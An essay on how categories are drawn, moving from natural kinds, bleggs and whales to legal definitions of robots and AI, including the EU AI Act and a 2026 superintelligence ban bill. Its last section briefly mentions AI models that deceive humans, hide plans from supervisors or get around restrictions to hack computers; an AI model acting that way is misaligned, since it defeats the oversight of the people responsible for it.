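Useful groupings can cut across each other. A chemist groups carbon-14 with carbon-12 because both are carbon, but an engineer who stores nuclear waste groups it with uranium, because both are radioactive and carbon-12 is not. A realist can reply that the numbers of protons and neutrons explain both groupings, so physics still has a single basic division. Such a division is harder to find in biology. Some brown bears on islands off Alaska have mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to cub, that is closer to a polar bear's than to other brown bears',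 though most of their remaining DNA is that of a brown bear. Both similarities are real, but grouping bears by maternal line puts these bears with polar bears, while grouping them by the rest of the genome puts them with other brown bears.

Pluralists accept that there are many real divisions, which serve different inquiries. Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* argues that everyday groups may be just as real as those of biologists. Onions, for example, may be a real class for cooks, because something about certain plants presumably makes them good for flavouring stews, even if biologists have no reason to group them together.

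Dupré doubts that "fish" was ever a scientific term. Dictionaries give a scientific-sounding definition that requires cold blood and gills, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. "Whale" has a similar problem, because people usually distinguish whales from dolphins by size, although toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales. Dupré concludes that scientists discovered that whales are mammals but could not have discovered that they are not fish. Parents could have taught their children that whales are mammalian fish. He grants that whales are not fish today, but only because almost all educated speakers refuse to call them fish.

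He is therefore a realist about groups of animals and something close to a conventionalist about the word "fish". The two views are compatible because the facts can determine what the members of a group have in common without determining which group a word names.

Conventionalists say that people also make the groups. Hennig reports that the philosopher Nelson Goodman refused to call any kinds "natural", and he agrees that the term is unhelpful if it gives some classifications special authority. He still wants observation to guide classification, and he wants scientists to agree that a classification is legitimate and useful, but not necessarily that it is the only one. With these conditions, conventionalism is hard to tell apart from Dupré's pluralism.

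### What a category ought to do

Socrates asked what justice is, and according to the magazine The Philosopher, many philosophers still present their work as a series of discoveries. Conceptual engineers instead ask what a category should do, and are willing to change it if it does that badly.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2000. She distinguished three questions: what people mean by a word, what the word picks out, and what we should want the concept for. She took up the third question for gender, and wanted a concept that would help to identify and fight injustice. She proposed, roughly, that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because it takes her body as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

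If Haslanger's definition reported ordinary usage, a woman whom nobody subordinates would be an obvious counterexample. Haslanger did not intend it to, so she could accept this result. The objection that she has changed the subject is more damaging. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had raised this problem for Carnap's explications, since a person who asks a question in ordinary words may get an answer to a different question. Mathematicians avoid the problem when they define ordered pairs because they agree on the one principle that a definition must preserve. People who argue about gender or robots have no such agreement, so a conceptual engineer has to defend the definition's purpose as well as the definition.

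### Bleggs and rubes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain how boundaries can depend on both facts and purposes in "A Human's Guide to Words", a series of essays from 2008. In one of them, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, he imagines a space with one dimension for each property a thing can have, so that every object is a point. A 70-gram robin is at 70 on the mass dimension and has other coordinates for its volume, colour and so on. Robins form a dense cloud of points, with sparrows and pigeons close by and penguins further away. A word such as "bird" names a dense region, which need not have necessary and sufficient conditions.

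This is similar to prototype theory, but Yudkowsky also makes claims about which words people ought to have. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, he invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If green-eyed people are no more likely than others to have black hair, and wiggins have nothing else in common, then the word does not help anyone infer anything. Yudkowsky calls such a word a lie, or at least an error, because defining a word implies that the group is worth distinguishing. That is too strong, since a film director who needs an actor with green eyes and black hair could use the word without inferring anything from it.

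His main example, in *Disguised Queries* (Read the Sequences), is a factory worker who sorts objects into two bins. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque. Rubes are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and translucent. The worker then finds a purple egg. It doesn't fit the definition of a blegg as a blue egg, but it is furry, flexible and opaque, so the supervisor tells the worker to put it in the blegg bin.

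The worker then learns why the factory sorts the objects. Bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, and both metals are useful in industry. A blegg now seems to be simply an object with vanadium inside, and the fur and colour only clues. However, about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium. The clues are weaker still for odd specimens, since 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard ones contain vanadium.

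Suppose a scanner finds palladium in an object that looks like an ordinary blegg. It should go in the rube bin, because the bins are for collecting metals. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, including those with palladium, and almost no rubes do, so someone who wants to know whether the object will glow should treat it as a blegg. "Is it a blegg?" is a disguised query, meaning that it stands in for a question about some other property. Here it could stand in for a question about metal or one about glow, and the two have different answers. Once someone knows the object's shape, texture, metal and glow, there may be nothing left to find out by asking whether it is really a blegg.

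Disputes about real categories can work the same way. A patient with flu who asks whether viruses are alive may want to know whether antibiotics will kill them. Antibiotics will not, because they attack bacterial structures that viruses lack, such as cell walls and ribosomes. The patient can learn this without a definition of life.

The method works less well if nobody knows which further question to ask. In the factory, someone had already discovered the metals. If life has an undiscovered nature, a biologist who asks whether viruses are alive may be asking about a property that no one can yet describe, and knowing every feature biologists currently measure would not answer the question. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he treats classification as guesswork about what things have in common. But it means people should not dismiss a question as verbal just because they cannot say what it stands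 for.

### Whales, fish and national borders

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that a category can never be factually wrong. He imagined a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag* (Hebrew for "fish"). Solomon replies that a *dag* is a finned creature that swims in the sea. He has a Ministry of Dag on the coast, staffed by sailors, and a ministry for land animals, staffed by people who hunt on horseback, and needs to know which should handle whale oil. Knowing that whales have tiny hairs and genes close to those of cows doesn't help him decide. Even if Solomon mastered genetics, he could keep using *dag* his way and suggest that the visitor invent another word for animals related by descent.

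In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether a charge on fish oil applied to whale oil. The jury ruled that it did, although a naturalist had testified that whales are not fish. The jurors were deciding who had to pay, which the anatomy of whales does not determine.

Alexander compared categories to national borders. A border that makes everyone miserable would be foolish but not false. Similarly, he thought a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it would serve no conceivable purpose. He applied this mainly to gender, arguing that classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with is a choice about where to draw a boundary, and that sparing them severe distress is a good reason to make that choice.

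Yudkowsky had already rejected the claim that categories cannot be wrong. In *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), he wrote that dolphins do not belong on a list of fish, even if someone insists the list is true by definition. He imagined a scientist who uses a single word for lightning, compasses and hypnotism, but not for light. Anyone trying to explain how the things in this category work would have trouble, because lightning and compasses share an explanation that also covers light but not hypnotism.

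The blogger Zack Davis developed this argument in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). In his *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, he later called the post a "stealth reply" to Alexander. He also had gender in mind, and thinks that people should argue for claims about it on the empirical merits and cannot make them true by definition. The post grants that ancient sailors had good use for a word covering both dolphins and salmon. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But the same person might wrongly predict that dolphins lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do. Dolphins resemble fish in some ways and other mammals in others.

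Davis uses a numerical example to show that a boundary commits its user to predictions. Suppose that things called Foos have three measurements close to (1, 2, 3), and equally common things called Quuxes have measurements close to (2, 4, 6). Someone redefines "Foo" to cover both. A person who really thinks in terms of the new category, and knows only that something is a Foo, should expect its second and third measurements to be the averages:

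(2 + 4)/2 = 3 and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5

Neither group has those measurements. After seeing that the first measurement is 2, the person could correctly expect 4 and 6, but only by remembering that there are two groups. The person has therefore kept the old categories and changed only their names.

This is a good argument against the idea that redefining a word has no downside. It does not show that Solomon made a mistake, because his officials could use *dag* without expecting whales to lay eggs. Redefining a word causes problems when listeners still use it in the old way.

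Davis went further in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He argued that adopting a category that misclassifies a certain share of things has the same effect as lying about them that often. A commenter objected that a speaker who openly states the new boundary deceives no one. A buyer who knows that a seller's "gold" includes some silver can adjust the price. Davis replied that whether a label is a lie depends on what people take it to mean. Both can therefore agree that the buyer has lost information, whether or not anyone was deceived.

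Davis also thinks the comparison with national borders is misleading, because the United States did not revise anyone's predictions when it bought Alaska. But a border does support predictions, such as which country's police will answer an emergency call. These predictions come true because people act on the border after drawing it. Decisions can therefore change what happens on each side of a border, while no decision by Solomon could make whales lay eggs. This difference also matters for categories of things that people make.

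### How much a boundary predicts

The predictive value of a boundary can be measured in bits, the unit that information theory uses for uncertainty. A yes-or-no property has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0 if the answer is certain. The mutual information between a label X and a property Y is how much a person who learns one finds out, on average, about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

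Here H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of the label and the property, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together.

Suppose half the machines in a warehouse are labeled "robot", and half stop by themselves when someone steps in front of them. Workers expect the labeled machines to stop and the others not to. If they are right about 90% of the machines, with errors equally common in both directions, then 45% of the machines are robots that stop, 5% are robots that do not, 5% are other machines that stop, and 45% are other machines that do not. The label and the property each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy is about 1.47 bits, so the label provides about 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits of information about whether a machine will stop.

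Under these assumptions, the formula simplifies to the following, where p is the share of correct predictions:

I = 1 − p log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Correct predictions | Information carried by the label (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

Workers would guess right half the time without looking at the labels. A boundary that raises this to 90% improves on guessing by four times as much as one that raises it to 60%, but it carries about 18 times as much information.

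Davis uses the same measure to show how a new boundary can destroy information. Suppose that a third of all jobs have high pay and an impressive title, and the rest have low pay and a modest title. Knowing the title then tells you the pay, which provides 0.918 bits of information. If companies then give impressive titles to half of the low-paid jobs, the title provides only about 0.25 bits of information about pay, even though nobody's pay has changed.

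These figures don't determine which property to predict. Suppose the warehouse could instead give the label "robot" to machines that workers can reprogram. The old label might predict stopping with 90% accuracy and reprogramming with 60%, and the new one might do the reverse. A safety officer should prefer the old boundary and an engineer the new one, although both labels carry the same total information about the two properties. Davis agrees that people choose what to predict, but argues that the data, not taste, then determine the boundary.

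People drawing a category boundary must also decide how bad each kind of error is. A worker who wrongly expects a machine to stop may be badly hurt, while one who wrongly expects it to keep going loses a few seconds. A safety officer could therefore reasonably restrict the label to machines that almost always stop, even if this made the workers' predictions less accurate overall.

Counting every property at once would not remove human purposes, because nobody has a complete list of properties and there is no neutral way to measure distance in Yudkowsky's space. Suppose one object is 1 metre long and weighs 10 kilograms. A second is 2 metres long and weighs the same, and a third is 1 metre long and weighs 12 kilograms. In metres and kilograms, the first object is 1 unit from the second and 2 from the third, so it is closer to the second. In centimetres and kilograms, it is 100 units from the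 second and still 2 from the third, so it is closer to the third. Statisticians can rescale each dimension to have the same spread or the same range, but a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* points out that these choices are equally arbitrary. Mutual information does not depend on the units, but it still needs a list of properties.

Realists have a stronger case when a category predicts many properties, including ones that nobody had in mind when drawing the boundary. Atomic number predicts density, melting point and chemical behaviour, so a jeweller, an electrician and a dentist can all use the same category of gold. A biologist can similarly defend classifying dolphins by descent, because ancestry predicts milk, warm blood and even details of dolphin cells that no one has examined yet. The purpose of the classification matters much more when a category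 predicts only one or two properties.

### Pluto

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" for the solar system. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it was no longer classified as a planet. Astronomers had to decide because they had recently found Eris, which is about Pluto's size and orbits further out. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris was not.

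The vote on the definition of "planet" looks like a clear case of convention. Alexander cites it as a decision by fiat, since the proposals the astronomers considered and rejected are on record. Critics complained that the requirement for a planet to have "cleared" its orbit is vague, and that even Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids.

But the astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The ratio is at least several thousand for all eight planets, about 0.3 for the asteroid Ceres and less than 0.1 for Pluto. The definition's wording is vague, but a threshold of 10 would give the same list of planets as a threshold of 1,000, because no known body in the solar system falls between them. Astronomers discovered that gap, and would have found it whatever the result of the vote.

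They did have to choose whether the word "planet" should mark it. The ratio predicts how a body affects its neighbours' orbits, which matters to people who study how the solar system formed. A geologist may care more about roundness, because a body with enough gravity to become round may also have a layered interior and an active surface. Pluto, for example, has glaciers of nitrogen ice, which a spacecraft found in 2015. Some planetary scientists therefore still call Pluto a planet, and many would include large round moons such as Titan. Pluralism fits this case best, because both groupings are real and support different predictions. Both remain useful whichever one the IAU chooses to call planets.

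### Why life and robots differ

Most researchers think life is a natural kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they are right, a future theory could correct our use of the word, as chemistry corrected the alchemists' use of "water". Such a theory, unlike a vote by biologists, might show that people who call viruses lifeless are mistaken.

Research could also show that there are many ways to be alive, as pluralism about life holds. Almost every known cell both has a metabolism and belongs to an evolving lineage, so on Earth either feature is a very good guide to the other. If explorers elsewhere found many systems that had a metabolism but didn't evolve, we could predict much less from calling something "alive" than we can now. The encyclopedia mentions the option of replacing the single word with "Metabolic Life" and "Evolutionary Life", but adds that few authors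 have adopted pluralism.

Robots are different because engineers can change what robots have in common. A comment on Davis's 2021 post describes how people can move a category by changing the things in it, for example by creating new species of tree. Robot makers have done this on a large scale. In 1980, someone who knew that a machine was a robot could be fairly sure it was fixed in place in a factory. Companies have since sold millions of robots that clean floors in homes. If the label's accuracy in predicting whether a machine stays in one place fell from 90% to 60%, it would lose about 95% of its information about that property, on the assumptions above, even though nobody had made a mistake about robots or changed a definition.

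A realist could answer that engineers cannot combine features however they like. A machine that walks over rough ground has to detect when it is slipping, work out a correction and move its legs, so sensors, processors and motors occur together for a physical reason. These parts may well form a real cluster, held together by the need for feedback. But automatic doors and ships' autopilots also depend on feedback, so the cluster does not match what people call robots. Engineers could not learn from studying it whether to call an autopilot a robot.

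Definitions can also change robots in a way they cannot change microbes. If a hospital buys only machines that meet a certain definition of "robot", manufacturers have a reason to add whatever feature the definition requires. The definition then becomes more accurate because manufacturers built machines to fit it.

People alter living things too, so the contrast with life is not absolute. Breeders have changed what dogs look like, and biologists have built xenobots from frog cells. But a new breed of dog still relies on the genetic code and cell machinery it inherited from its ancestors, which nobody designed. Robots inherit nothing comparable from the Unimate, and a manufacturer can replace every part of the design in the next model and still call it a robot.

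## Legal definitions of robots and AI

To apply a tax or safety rule to a machine, a judge must classify it, even if engineers will soon change such machines. American judges have done this for more than half a century. The law professor Ryan Calo and his assistants reviewed hundreds of cases involving robots, and he describes several in *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*. In many, it hardly mattered that the machine was a robot. For example, a robotic lawnmower injured a cameraman on a film set, but the legal issue would have been much the same if a stage light had fallen on him. In other cases, the result depended on whether an ordinary word applied to a robot.

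### Toys, puppets and mutants

In 1958, a customs court had to classify an imported toy called a "mechanical walking robot". If the toy represented something animate, it would count as a doll and be taxed at a lower rate. The court reasoned that a robot represents a human being, but the toy represented only a robot, so it did not represent anything animate and did not qualify for the lower rate. This distinction is doubtful, because a photograph of a painting of a horse still shows a horse, and it has little to do with import duties. The court was using "animate" to decide whether the toy should be taxed like a doll, and it might have been more useful to ask whether children wanted it instead of a doll or instead of a clockwork car.

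Maryland taxed food sold "where there is furnished a performance". At Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, life-size mechanical puppets sang and danced while customers ate. In 1987, a Maryland court decided that the tax did not apply because the puppets, as preprogrammed machines, lacked the spontaneity of a performer. By deciding whether the puppets performed, the court was in effect deciding whether the restaurants sold the kind of entertainment that the legislature meant to tax. Spontaneity was a reasonable clue in 1987, when such a show was much like a jukebox with moving parts. But a restaurant could now install puppets that make up songs about the customers. Under the court's test, it might then have to pay the tax, although it would be selling much the same entertainment.

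Toy Biz imported figures of Marvel comic-book characters. The duty was 12% on dolls, which represented human beings, and 6.8% on toys representing "non-human creatures (for example, robots and monsters)". According to Calo's *A Short Tour Of Robot Case Law*, Toy Biz and the US government eventually agreed that Robot Wolverine was not human, but other figures were harder to classify. The X-Men, for instance, are mutants with human parents, and many of their stories are about people who wrongly refuse to treat them as human. In 2003, the Court of International Trade ruled that the figures were not human, so Toy Biz owed the lower duty.

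The label "human" only determined which of two tariff rates applied. An importer paid less in 1958 if a toy robot counted as animate, and in 2003 if a figure counted as non-human, so we can learn little about robots or mutants from either ruling. A 2007 revision of the international tariff codes put dolls and other toys under one heading, so customs officers no longer had to choose between them.

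Judges can also interpret a legal term in light of the law's purpose. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) discusses whether a salvage team possesses a shipwreck that it visits only with an unmanned submarine. A team that possesses a wreck can keep rivals away. In the late 1980s, a federal court accepted that a team could possess a wreck more than two kilometres down, where no diver could go, by watching it on a live camera and working on it with remote-controlled arms. The ruling extended "possession" to a case that older law had not foreseen, and it fitted salvage law's purpose of rewarding people for recovering lost property.

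The Maryland court's view of robots was common. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2016) finds that judges also use the word for people, such as a witness whose testimony sounds rehearsed, and that they nearly always mean something that looks and acts like a person but has no discretion. Calo thinks this picture is increasingly out of date. Regulators rely on comparisons too. The Federal Aviation Administration decided that delivery drones were "aircraft", which severely limited their use. If it had compared them to carrier pigeons, it would have had no authority over them. The FDA compared surgical robots to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which sped up their approval, but Calo notes that later reports to the agency describe failures that ordinary keyhole surgery generally doesn't have. The FDA later said that such a device is "not actually a robot", but its earlier comparison probably mattered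 more to patients.

### A survey of AI definitions

In these cases, judges applied old words to new machines, but legislators who write laws about AI can choose their own definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the legal scholar Paul Weitzel, reviews 100 laws, regulations, national strategies and international agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel found them through news reports, law firms' bulletins, tracking services, think tanks and searches by country. He coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped similar words, counting "learning" and "adapting", for example, as one element.

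Thirty-two of the 100 policies did not define AI. The table shows how often each element appeared, with its share of the remaining 68.

| Element of the definition | Policies | Share of the 68 with a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 | 79% |
| What the AI runs on, usually a machine | 48 | 71% |
| The word "system" | 48 | 71% |
| Learning or adapting | 46 | 68% |
| Generating output | 42 | 62% |
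| Imitating human abilities | 36 | 53% |
| Objectives or goals | 33 | 49% |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 | 46% |
| A specific technique, such as statistical modelling | 17 | 25% |

The most common element is missing from 14 of the 68 definitions, a pattern that resembles Wittgenstein's account of games. This does not prove that legislators disagree about what AI is, because two definitions can use different words and still cover the same systems. But some of the differences seem to reflect a real dispute. The only negative correlation in the survey is between imitating humans and generating output, and Weitzel connects this with an old argument among AI researchers over whether to define AI by how it thinks or by what it does.

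Weitzel did all the coding himself, so the survey doesn't show how far another reader would agree. Counting autonomy and decision-making separately would give two smaller numbers in place of the 54. He meant to include only policies that governments had enacted or adopted, but his sources include a Turkish proposal and a Taiwanese draft. The figure of 32 is also less worrying than it may seem, because it includes statements from international summits, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which impose no duties that depend on a definition. A missing definition matters more in a binding law, and Weitzel found some binding laws without one.

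Weitzel claims that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would count a sundial as AI. Some policies, for example, describe AI as an "engineered" system. A dictionary defines "engineered" as designed and built using scientific principles, and people design sundials using astronomy. Elsewhere, he gives the same fraction for definitions that would include a dollar-store calculator. The two figures should probably differ, because a definition limited to computers would exclude the sundial but might include the calculator. Still, his examples are good evidence that many definitions are too broad if they are meant as sufficient conditions.

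Definitions based on imitating people can be both too broad and too narrow. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, picked out keywords and replied with stock phrases from a script about a page and a half long. It convinced many people that it was intelligent, so a definition based on seeming human might include it. The same definition could exclude a powerful system whose abilities are unlike ours. Weitzel makes the point with animals, noting that IQ tests don't measure a hawk's eyesight or a bird's navigation.

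None of the policies in the survey defines "system", and Weitzel considers this a critical mistake. EU law treats hiring software as high-risk. Suppose an app that hires outdoor workers checks a separate weather app to estimate how many to hire. If the weather app is part of the hiring system because the hiring app cannot work without it, its makers may have to follow the rules for high-risk AI, although they may never have heard of the hiring app. By the same standard, much of the internet would be part of the system. Requiring a system to have a single owner would not help, because most programs rely on libraries of code that other people wrote and maintain.

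### The EU's definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act has been the most prominent law on AI, and according to Weitzel it uses the most common definition. The definition has applied since February 2025 and has seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
2. Its designers intend it to operate with varying levels of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
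5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Its outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Most of these elements exclude little, as a pocket calculator shows. It is a machine, and it multiplies without help once someone has pressed the keys. Its objective is to give the right answer. The phrase "such as" leaves the list of outputs open, and a number on the display can influence what a shopkeeper charges. The third element excludes nothing, because a system that "may" adapt need not do so. Only the fifth element, inference, clearly excludes the calculator.

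In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the definition. They do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines count biological systems as machines if they can compute, which answers one of Weitzel's questions. They also interpret "varying levels of autonomy" as requiring some independence from people, which excludes systems that work only under full manual control. But a system can have enough independence even if a person supplies all its input.

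The guidelines use inference to distinguish AI from simpler software. They include both machine learning, in which a system derives its method from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which it reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded. They exclude some systems that they describe as capable of narrow inference, because these systems have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

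**A spreadsheet.** A spreadsheet that adds up sales is not an AI system under the guidelines, which exclude standard spreadsheet software without AI functions. But suppose a bank uses a spreadsheet to predict whether people will repay a loan:

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × income + c × debt))

The bank enters its records of past loans, and the spreadsheet uses a method called logistic regression to find the values of a, b and c that fit them best. Nobody at the bank chose these values, so the spreadsheet has inferred from data how to generate a prediction and seems to meet all seven elements. However, the guidelines discuss linear and logistic regression among established optimisation methods, which they partly exclude as basic data processing. The passage is unclear enough that lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the bank's spreadsheet.

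The answer matters because the AI Act classifies the use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the guidelines exclude logistic regression, a bank could avoid the Act's duties by using it instead of a neural network. The law would be underinclusive, because a rejected applicant would be no better off. A defender of the exclusion could reply that a formula with three numbers is easy to check, and that the Act is partly a response to systems that are hard to understand. That is a reasonable argument for lighter duties, but a simple formula can still discriminate.

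A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead, assumes that each player will choose their best move, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. A programmer might write the formula by hand, giving a pawn 1 point and a queen 9. The guidelines give such a program as an example of something outside the definition, because it does not need to learn from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same kind of search, and people have long regarded it as a landmark in AI.

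The reason for excluding the chess program is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition. Learning after deployment is optional, and early medical expert systems count as AI under the guidelines although doctors supplied their rules. A program that reasons from a doctor's rules about symptoms does not obviously infer more than one that reasons from a programmer's rules about chess. The Commission's 2021 proposal avoided this problem with a list of techniques that included search and optimisation methods. That list would have covered the chess program, but also a great deal of ordinary software.

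In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the chess program that had learned to evaluate positions from data. This change seems to have made Stockfish qualify as an AI system, though it still plays by searching ahead and poses no new danger.

A chatbot built on a large language model is clearly an AI system under the Act, because it learned from data how to produce text. A file containing only the model is not an AI system, because a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act) treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

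The table compares the wording of the definition with the way the recitals and guidelines interpret it.

| Case | Definition alone | With recitals and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that adds up sales | Probably not | Not an AI system |
| Spreadsheet that fits a credit formula | AI system | Unclear |
| Chess program with a handwritten formula | Unclear | Not an AI system |
| Chess program with a trained neural network | AI system | AI system |
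| Medical expert system | Unclear | AI system |
| Chatbot built on a language model | AI system | AI system |
| Language model alone | Unclear | Not an AI system, but covered separately |

The guidelines make the definition more useful operationally by giving examples that a company can compare with its product. The definition is still theoretically weak, because the examples do not follow from any single account of inference.

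The definition's breadth does less harm than Weitzel's sundial example suggests, because most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. If a court decided that a calculator was an AI system, its manufacturer would still have almost no duties under the Act. Excluding a system by mistake is more serious, because no later part of the Act would cover it. A definition that is too broad is therefore better than one that is too narrow, although companies still have to pay lawyers to tell them whether it covers their systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems and simplifying other parts of the Act, but not changing the definition of an AI system.

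### California's bot law

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, defines a bot narrowly as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Menaldo (2019), in *I Am Robot*, calls it the first regulation of its kind in the United States. A person breaks the law only by using a bot to communicate online with someone in California, intending both to mislead them about its artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

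The definition of "bot" is too broad on its own, since it includes an account that automatically posts earthquake measurements. The law still doesn't restrict such an account, because it requires intent and the owner is not trying to trick anyone into buying or voting. A rough definition of "bot" is therefore enough for this law, as a rough definition of "AI system" is for the AI Act.

But the same requirements make the law underinclusive. A company could run a chatbot that pretends to be a lonely person's friend without breaking this law, as long as it sold nothing and did not try to influence a vote. The definition also misses some accounts that deceive people in the way the law was meant to stop. If a campaign worker writes half of an account's posts and a program writes the rest, the account is not a bot because a person wrote too many of them. Fifty employees who pretend to be five thousand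 satisfied customers are not using bots either, even if they do as much damage.

Language models have added a case of open texture. When legislators wrote the law in 2018, they could assume that either a person or a program had composed a message. Now an employee can ask a language model for a hundred sales messages, glance at them and send them. The messages are "the result of a person" in the sense that the employee requested and approved them, but no person wrote them. The statute leaves open which sense applies. A court could ask whether customers would feel deceived, but some would object to machine-written messages and others only if no one read their replies.

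California has written a second definition for companion chatbots. The law, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. This duty applies even if the operator isn't selling anything, and it doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so many of those fall under the older law, which does require intent. A business must therefore work out which kind of bot it has to know which law applies.

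### Vehicles without drivers

American vehicle rules had a different problem, because they were written on the assumption that every vehicle had a human driver. The federal safety standards defined a driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how this definition applied to a car it was developing, which had no steering wheel or pedals. In February 2016, the agency replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver for many purposes.

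That answer still left a standard that required the driver to work the brakes with a foot control, which a computer cannot do. NHTSA said it could not remove such a requirement by interpretation. Google would have to seek an exemption, or the agency would have to change the rule through its formal process. "Driver" had meant at least two things, whoever controls the car and a human body in the front seat. The same person had always been both, just as the woman who produced the egg was once always the woman who gave birth.

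Rules that assume a human body are overinclusive when they apply to a vehicle that carries no people. Nuro built a small delivery vehicle, the R2, with no room for people. Safety standards still required it to have mirrors and a windshield, even though it had no driver to use them. In 2020, NHTSA granted Nuro a temporary exemption from these requirements and from part of the rule on rear-view cameras. The exemption let Nuro replace hard mirrors and glass with parts less likely to hurt a pedestrian, so applying the rules literally might have made the vehicle more dangerous.

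The assumption that a driver is human also leaves a gap. Federal standards mostly regulate a vehicle's equipment, while states test people before letting them drive alone. In 2025 no federal standard required a comparable test of driving software. Some states, including California, have filled part of the gap by requiring companies to get permits.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver, and explained that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Police can now respond to a violation without anyone having to decide whether the car, its software or the company is the driver.

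NHTSA has been removing the assumption of a human driver one standard at a time. In 2022, it rewrote its crash-protection rules so that they could apply to vehicles without manual controls, and exempted vehicles that carry only goods from some of them. In September 2025, it announced plans to revise the standards on gear selection, windshield wiping and defrosting, and lights. This is slow, but a single new definition of "driver" would not be much better, because the wiper rule depends on whether anyone looks through the windshield, while a speeding rule depends on who is responsible for the car's speed. If "driver" meant the software in both rules, a robotaxi would still need wipers even though its software does not see through the windshield.

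### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make it a crime to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. The bill depends on a much more difficult definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system would qualify if it exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

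The first of these conditions had been broader. Earlier that month, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Existing models already do as well as most people at a broad range of tasks, including translation, programming and school examinations, so that wording might have included them. The later wording, "most", is stricter, but applying it requires counting domains. If translation between each pair of languages is a separate domain, a good translation program exceeds human performance in thousands of them. A court would also have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field.

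The bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

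This rule bans any system with at least one of the six features, so of the 64 possible combinations it allows only the one with none of them. The wording of each feature matters a great deal, because a single broad one is enough to ban a system. The word "deceive", for example, covers poker programs that bluff and ELIZA, which misled people with a page and a half of script. Nobody wants to imprison the programmers, but the word alone does not distinguish their programs from a model that hides a plan from the people supervising it.

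Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would ban AI that companies are already developing. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. The article also cites a November 2026 estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Reason points out that the bill would ban a system that can "automate" research however much it speeds research up, so the ban would apply even if a doubling doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research.

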